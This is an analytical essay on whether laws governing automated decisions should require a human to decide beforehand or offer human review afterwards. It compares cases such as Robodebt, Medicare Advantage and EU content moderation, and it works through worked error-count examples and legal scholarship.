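An employer that plants known mistakes in its employees' queue learns how many they catch, but a lawmaker choosing between the two rules needs to know more. It matters how many wronged people would object, whether a reversal could still repair the harm, and whether anyone would look for the cause. The seven cases differ on all of these:

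| Case | Form | Can a reversal undo the harm? | Who must act first | Contested, then reversed | Did errors lead to system correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | Human decision before fielding many autonomous weapons, but not before every shot | No | The armed forces | No appeal exists | Apparently, after the Patriot shootdowns |
| GDPR Article 22 | Human decision, with human review inside the exceptions | Often | The company, or the person under an exception | Unknown | The article doesn't require it |
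| EU platform work | Human decision, then review | The account yes, the lost weeks only with compensation | The platform | Unknown | Required for future decisions only |
| Colorado | Human review | Often for a loan, rarely for a flat | The person | No data before 2027 | The Act doesn't require it |
| Medicare Advantage | Both | The money yes, lost health often not | The insurer's clinician, then the patient | 11.5%, then 80.7% | The published figures don't show it |
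| EU content moderation | Human review | The post yes, a missed event no | The user | 0.7–9%, then 10–46% | Seldom visibly |
| Robodebt | Human review | Only in part | The recipient | About one tribunal ruling on averaging per 900 people, 79% against the department | Yes, after more than four years |

Where a contest rate is known, people challenged fewer than one in eight decisions. The table also suggests that the number of decisions influences lawmakers at least as much as whether a decision can be reversed. The EU requires a human to decide before a platform suspends a courier for two days, but it lets software close a social media account that earns its owner a living. Platforms suspend far fewer couriers than accounts, so employees can decide each courier's case.

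### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose *W* adverse decisions are wrong. Under a human-decision rule, the person deciding catches a share *d* of them, and the number that take effect is

*W*(1 − *d*).

Under a human-review rule, a share *c* of the wronged people contest the decision and a share *r* of those win, which leaves

*W*(1 − *cr*).

These shares differ from the contest and reversal rates in the table, which also count people whom the software treated correctly.

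In a hypothetical agency, software proposes 1,000,000 refusals of a benefit in a year, and 50,000 are wrong. If employees check every refusal before it takes effect and catch 40 percent of the mistakes, 30,000 wrong refusals remain. If refusals instead take effect immediately, and 10 percent of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, reviewers correct 4,000 wrong refusals and 46,000 remain.

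The reviewers in this example are twice as good at recognising a mistake as the employees who check beforehand, but they correct far fewer because nine out of ten mistakes never reach them. They would correct as many as the employees if half of the wronged people contested their decisions. Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the mistakes that people contest.

The federal inspectors' sample of Medicare Advantage refusals provides one of the few estimates of *cr* from real decisions. Insurers had reversed about three of every 13 wrong refusals within three months, so *cr* was about 0.23. To do as well, a check beforehand would have had to catch about 23 percent of the mistakes. Participants in the experiment on emissions figures caught a larger share than that, even of the wrong figures that were hardest to spot. But clinicians had probably already reviewed many of the Medicare refusals,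 so the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

Checking a million refusals for five minutes each takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 52 full-time employees. Suppose 20,000 people appeal, 5,000 of them wrongly refused and 15,000 correctly. At an hour per appeal, reviewers need only 20,000 hours, but they also correct fewer mistakes. Each corrected mistake takes five hours of work under the human-review rule and about four under the human-decision rule.

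An agency with only 20,000 staff hours could give each of the million files 72 seconds. Its employees would surely catch fewer than 40 percent of the mistakes at that pace, but they would need to catch only 8 percent to match the reviewers. Whether they could depends on the kind of mistake, because 72 seconds is long enough to notice a mistyped income but too short to phone anyone and ask about it.

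At the scale of EU content moderation, it is unrealistic for humans to check every decision beforehand. Spending five minutes on each of the 3.8 billion decisions that platforms recorded in 180 days would take 317 million hours. A full-time employee works about 800 hours in that time, so the platforms would need about 400,000 people.

Agencies often don't know *d*. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a Dutch benefits tool. According to a public register of algorithms, the tool only supports caseworkers, who have the final say. The paper calls it a strong assumption that a caseworker will catch the tool's errors. If a population record is out of date, for instance, the caseworker may miss the error because the whole office trusts the software. The tool's fundamental rights assessment didn't report error rates, so an outsider can't tell how much the caseworkers add.

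The chance of winning an appeal depends partly on what evidence the person can obtain. *Beyond Explanation* compares 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, people with no access to evidence about the system won one of 11 cases, while those with full or partial access won 101 of 109. According to the paper, selection probably explains much of this gap, since strong cases attract good lawyers. The sorting of cases was also somewhat circular, because a borderline case counted as having partial access if the claimant could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that would be more likely to win anyway.

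Evidence doesn't help a claim that the law doesn't recognise. All six cases against US platforms in that collection failed despite full access, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability. *r* can therefore be zero for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's skill.

### When many errors have one cause

Now suppose a single fault caused 25,000 of the 50,000 wrong refusals, and one successful appeal obliges the agency to reopen every case the fault affected. The agency then corrects all 25,000. Individual appeals correct 8 percent of the other 25,000, which leaves 23,000 wrong refusals, fewer than the 30,000 left by the human-decision rule.

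The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the agency that hears appeals learns from its mistakes. If the other agency traced its employees' objections to the same fault and reopened the cases they had missed, only 15,000 wrong refusals would remain. In this example, if an agency starts with 46,000 wrong refusals, a duty to reopen similar cases helps more than switching to a rule that humans must decide.

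But employees can trace a fault only if they notice it. Nothing in the courier's file suggested that the map pin was at the wrong gate. Suppose the agency's employees likewise can't see the common fault but catch 80 percent of all other mistakes. They still catch 40 percent overall, and 30,000 wrong refusals remain, but none of their objections would lead the agency to the fault. The people affected can supply the missing information.

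*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. A model uses a fixed set of facts about each person, but someone who contests a decision can bring up a fact outside that set. The paper calls this overruling evidence and proves that, under its assumptions, taking it into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof doesn't cover a reviewer who ignores or misunderstands the new fact.

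A human decision beforehand can also make a later challenge harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that if a human had the final say, the person affected must find out how that human used the software's recommendation as well as how the software produced it. The human may have misused a sound recommendation. That is another argument for making employees give reasons even when they agree with the software.

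Successful appeals do not make an agency look for a common cause of the errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* rightly observes that one person's challenge can uncover a systemic error, but Facebook kept removing a Colombian cartoon even as people repeatedly won appeals to restore it.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas count wrong final decisions, but not how long people wait. Under the human-review rule, all 50,000 wronged people lose the benefit at first, and the 4,000 who win their appeals may wait two months to get it back. Under the human-decision rule, everyone waits in a queue. Waiting does no harm to people whose existing payments the software proposes to end. For first-time applicants, a three-day queue adds up to three million days of waiting, though mostly for people who aren't entitled to the benefit.

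Some harm also remains after a reversal, whereas a human who stops a mistake beforehand prevents all of its harm. Let *u* be the share of the harm that a reversal undoes. Measured in harm rather than decisions, the human-review rule leaves *W*(1 − *cru*). For a refund of a mistaken charge, *u* may be close to 1. If late rehabilitation is half as useful to a patient as timely rehabilitation, *u* is 0.5, and the 4,000 successful appeals repair as much harm as 2,000 complete reversals. For a missile strike, *u* is zero, so raising *c* or *r* does not reduce the harm.

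Humans also overrule software that was right. Suppose the employees who check the million refusals wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 950,000 correct ones. That adds 19,000 mistakes to the 30,000 they missed, for a total of 49,000. If the reviewers wrongly grant 3,000 of the 15,000 unfounded appeals, the total under the appeal rule also rises to 49,000, from 46,000. But under the human-decision rule, 16,000 fewer people are wrongly refused and 16,000 more who don't qualify are paid.

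### What legal scholars recommend

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation undermines both individual hearings and public rulemaking. Programmers change a policy when they translate it into code, often without meaning to, and the public gets no chance to comment on the new version. Colorado's benefits system, for example, included a question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars. A person harmed by such a change can ask for a hearing, but the hearing officer is likely to presume that the computer is right.

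Citron also criticises how the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* treats the cost of examining software. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find out why a system ended one child's health cover. No judge would order that for one child, but if the same fault affected 5,000 people, the examination would cost $40 per person. Citron would let courts count the future benefits to all of them, so that a single hearing could justify correcting the whole system.

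She proposes that officers explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's output, and that agencies test a system on hypothetical cases before launch and after every policy change. Such testing is cheaper than finding a fault through thousands of hearings, and it protects people who would never ask for a hearing. But it only helps if managers act on the results, which Robodebt's managers didn't do after their pilot.

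*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends an individual right to challenge automated decisions, as a supplement to rules that govern systems in advance. It sorts such rights along two axes, from precise rules to broad standards and from procedure to substance. "A different employee must answer within 14 days" would be a precise procedural rule, while "the platform must not close an account unfairly" would be a broad substantive standard. A deadline is easy to enforce against a company with millions of cases, but the company can meet it with a worthless answer.

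One of their case studies, the US law on credit card billing errors, shows that private companies can handle a strong right to contest. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within two billing cycles. This works partly because the dispute is over money, so either side can be fully repaid later. The same approach would be harder to apply to a dispute over a flat that someone else wants to rent.

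Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, are more sceptical of adding a human to individual decisions. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker worried about a machine's weaknesses adds a human to supply the missing strengths, but forgets that the combination has weaknesses of its own. For example, a person who has to stay alert while software does most of the work may perform poorly.

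They propose deciding what the human is for and then regulating the whole arrangement, including the software's design, the person's working conditions and the organisation. They take lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They also list roles other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. The formulas above measure only corrected errors. A driver may reasonably want a person to hear her side even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But if the human is there to treat her with dignity, an employee who silently approves her file doesn't do that, because she never meets him.

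Crootof and her co-authors don't say whether a given decision needs a human at all, partly because they disagree about it. The Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that individual appeals can make things worse. It cites research going back to the 1950s in which adding human judgment to a statistical tool tended to increase errors. It also argues that richer families are more likely to appeal predicted exam grades, including correct ones.

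Appeals can produce unequal results even when software makes the same number of errors in rich and poor districts. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a rich district and 1,000 in a poor one. If 20 percent of those refused in the rich district appeal, 5 percent in the poor district do, and reviewers grant 80 percent of appeals in both, 840 wrong refusals remain in the rich district and 960 in the poor one. Requiring a human decision before the act avoids this inequality because nobody has to request human review.

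The claim about accuracy is weaker. The older research mostly compared human judgment with a formula applied to much the same information, whereas a good appeal adds information. The essay's preferred solution is a right to a well-calibrated system, which mandatory audits would enforce. This addresses errors that nobody contests, but if an audit finds a 5 percent error rate, none of the 50,000 people can learn from that figure alone that their refusal was wrong.

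Audits can also fail when the auditors benefit from a good result. Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly picked 5 percent of its draft decisions for a quality review, so that judges could correct legal errors before issuing the decisions. The researchers compared these cases with the rest and found no appreciable effect on later appeals or reversals. They concluded that the programme's design was probably responsible, because the board used it to report a high accuracy rate, which finding more errors would have lowered.

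*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) rejects the aggregate approach. It argues that vulnerable people should not have to give up basic procedural rights because a calculation suggests they would be better off on average, and it would keep core rights in all but trivial or routine cases. This is a good objection to using the formulas to deny someone a hearing, but it doesn't settle which form to use for a million routine decisions, since a legislature still has to decide where to assign the employees it can afford.

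### Designs that use both forms

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, whether a human must make a decision depends on its effects. Departments fill in a questionnaire that assigns each system a level from I to IV. Software alone may make decisions at levels I and II, where the effects are reversible and brief, or likely to be. A human must make the final decision at level III, where the effects are hard to reverse, and at level IV, where they are irreversible. At every level, departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

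In the example, suppose 200,000 of the million refusals would do lasting harm, and 10,000 of those are wrong. Employees check these 200,000 before they take effect and catch 4,000 mistakes. The other 800,000 refusals take effect immediately, and appeals correct 3,200 of the 40,000 mistakes among them. This leaves 42,800 wrong refusals, even before counting appeals against the employees' decisions. The total is only slightly better than the 46,000 under review alone, but an appeal might have come too late for more than half of the mistakes corrected here. The work takes about 33,000 hours instead of 83,000.

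The questionnaire is the weak point because the department that wants to use the software answers it, and a lower impact level means less work for that department. Impact per decision is also an incomplete measure, since a small error that affects 400,000 people can do more total harm than a serious one that affects 12.

The EU's AI Act instead adds a second person. Under Article 14(5), which does not yet apply, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that finds a face in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each independently caught 40 percent of false matches, both would miss 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so together they would catch 64 percent. But they look at the same two photographs, so they will tend to miss the same lookalikes. Each may also take less care because the other is checking too. Uber's use of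 a two-person fraud team also failed to persuade the Amsterdam judges.

Article 14(5) also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can drop it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. These are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a false match.

Suspending a decision during an appeal brings a human-review rule closer to a human-decision rule for people who contest, and undisputed cases still need no employee. But someone with a hopeless case can appeal just to gain time. If 15,000 people with unfounded appeals each receive a $500 monthly payment for two more months, the agency pays out $15 million, some of which it may recover. A short deadline for the reviewer limits that cost better than making it harder to appeal. Suspension doesn't protect people who don't respond, so it should come with notices that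 people actually receive.

A random audit reaches those people. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 of the million refusals. If 50 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The fault behind 25,000 refusals would appear in the sample about 25 times, and a competent auditor would notice the pattern. A rarer fault that affected 1,000 people would appear once on average, with a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. About 80 of those 1,000 people would appeal and win, so appeals would be better at revealing the rarer fault if someone sorted the successful ones by cause.

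Neither form works if the auditor looks only at the file. He has to call the courier, because the distance in the file matches the location data and he would otherwise confirm the closure of her account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people who review a system's aggregate performance as "over the loop", and notes that they need a record of what the system did as well as what it predicted. A list of fraud scores, for example, would not show which accounts the platform closed.

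The duty to reopen similar cases would have made the most difference in Robodebt and the cartoon case. It requires records that link each decision to the rule and data behind it, because without them an agency can't find the other 24,999 people. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) recounts that early US benefits systems lacked such audit trails, which made even individual decisions hard to challenge.

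This duty also gives an agency more reason to avoid losing. If one ruling means reopening 25,000 cases, the agency will be tempted to pay the appellant before anyone rules, much as Australia's department left Carney's decisions unchallenged to avoid a public ruling. The duty should therefore begin when the agency learns of a fault, whether from a ruling, a settlement, an employee or an audit. Someone outside the agency also has to decide which cases count as similar, because "other refusals on the same day" and "other refusals using the same formula" can differ by tens of thousands of people.

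Groups could help to enforce it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving affected groups their own right to contest AI systems. A couriers' union could then challenge the rule that treats 300 metres as proof of fraud, without waiting for one courier to take her own case far enough. The union would also see patterns across its members' cases that no single courier could. Couriers outside the union would benefit only if it chose to challenge a fault that also affects them.

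### How easily each rule can be removed

A rule stops protecting people once an official withdraws it. In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security issued Directive 139-08, a policy on its own use of AI. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive barred staff from relying on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement action, civil enforcement or the denial of government benefits. This works like a rule requiring a human decision, though the word "sole" leaves the same gap as "solely" in GDPR Article 22.

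A revised version took effect in September 2026. It keeps the ban, which covers arrests, searches and seizures, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions. The news site MeriTalk reports that the officer must consult the relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver can't override a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy.

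FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review a waiver independently, that neither Congress nor the public has to be told about it, and that it never expires. The department could fix each of these faults without giving up the power to make exceptions. For example, a waiver that lapsed after 90 days would force the officer to justify it again.

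The limit on the waiver gives some protection. An arrest still needs probable cause under the Constitution, and *Goldberg* still protects someone who loses welfare payments. But these rules, unlike the directive, don't expressly require a human to consider the evidence before the department acts. A person arrested because of a false match might win in court later and might never learn that an official had waived the ban.

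The department can also remove protection without a waiver, by reclassifying a system as not "high-impact". The revised directive requires human oversight only for high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The earlier version required it for any AI that affected rights or safety and for AI used in significant or final decisions. Under White House budget office rules, high-impact uses also need testing, trained staff and a way to appeal, so reclassifying a system can remove both the human check before a decision and the appeal after it.

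FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes such a case. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and deleted what it had written about managing the tool's risks. The department did explain a similar change to a visa database, saying that officers use it as an advanced search function.

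Homeland Security Investigations, which pursues smuggling and cybercrime, classified some planned tools the same way. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* reports that it did so because the outputs only support decisions and people review them before anyone acts. This earlier human review is thus a reason not to require an appeal process, as it is under GDPR Article 22.

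The Pentagon can rewrite its weapons directive without asking Congress. A statute is harder to remove because a legislature has to vote in public, but it isn't permanent. The UK Parliament replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with a right to review, and Colorado rewrote its law before it took effect. Constitutional rulings such as *Goldberg* last longest, although the Supreme Court limited that ruling within six years.

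Staff cuts also weaken the two forms differently, even when the wording of the rule stays the same. Under a human-decision rule, proposed refusals pile up until managers either hire people or let the remaining employees spend less time on each file. The people affected can't tell that the checks have become shorter, because they never saw the longer ones. Under a human-review rule, refusals continue as before and only those who appeal notice the delay, but they know when the answer was due and can complain if it is late. A legislature could expose both problems by requiring agencies to publish the median time per file, the share of proposals that employees reject, and the time people wait for a review.
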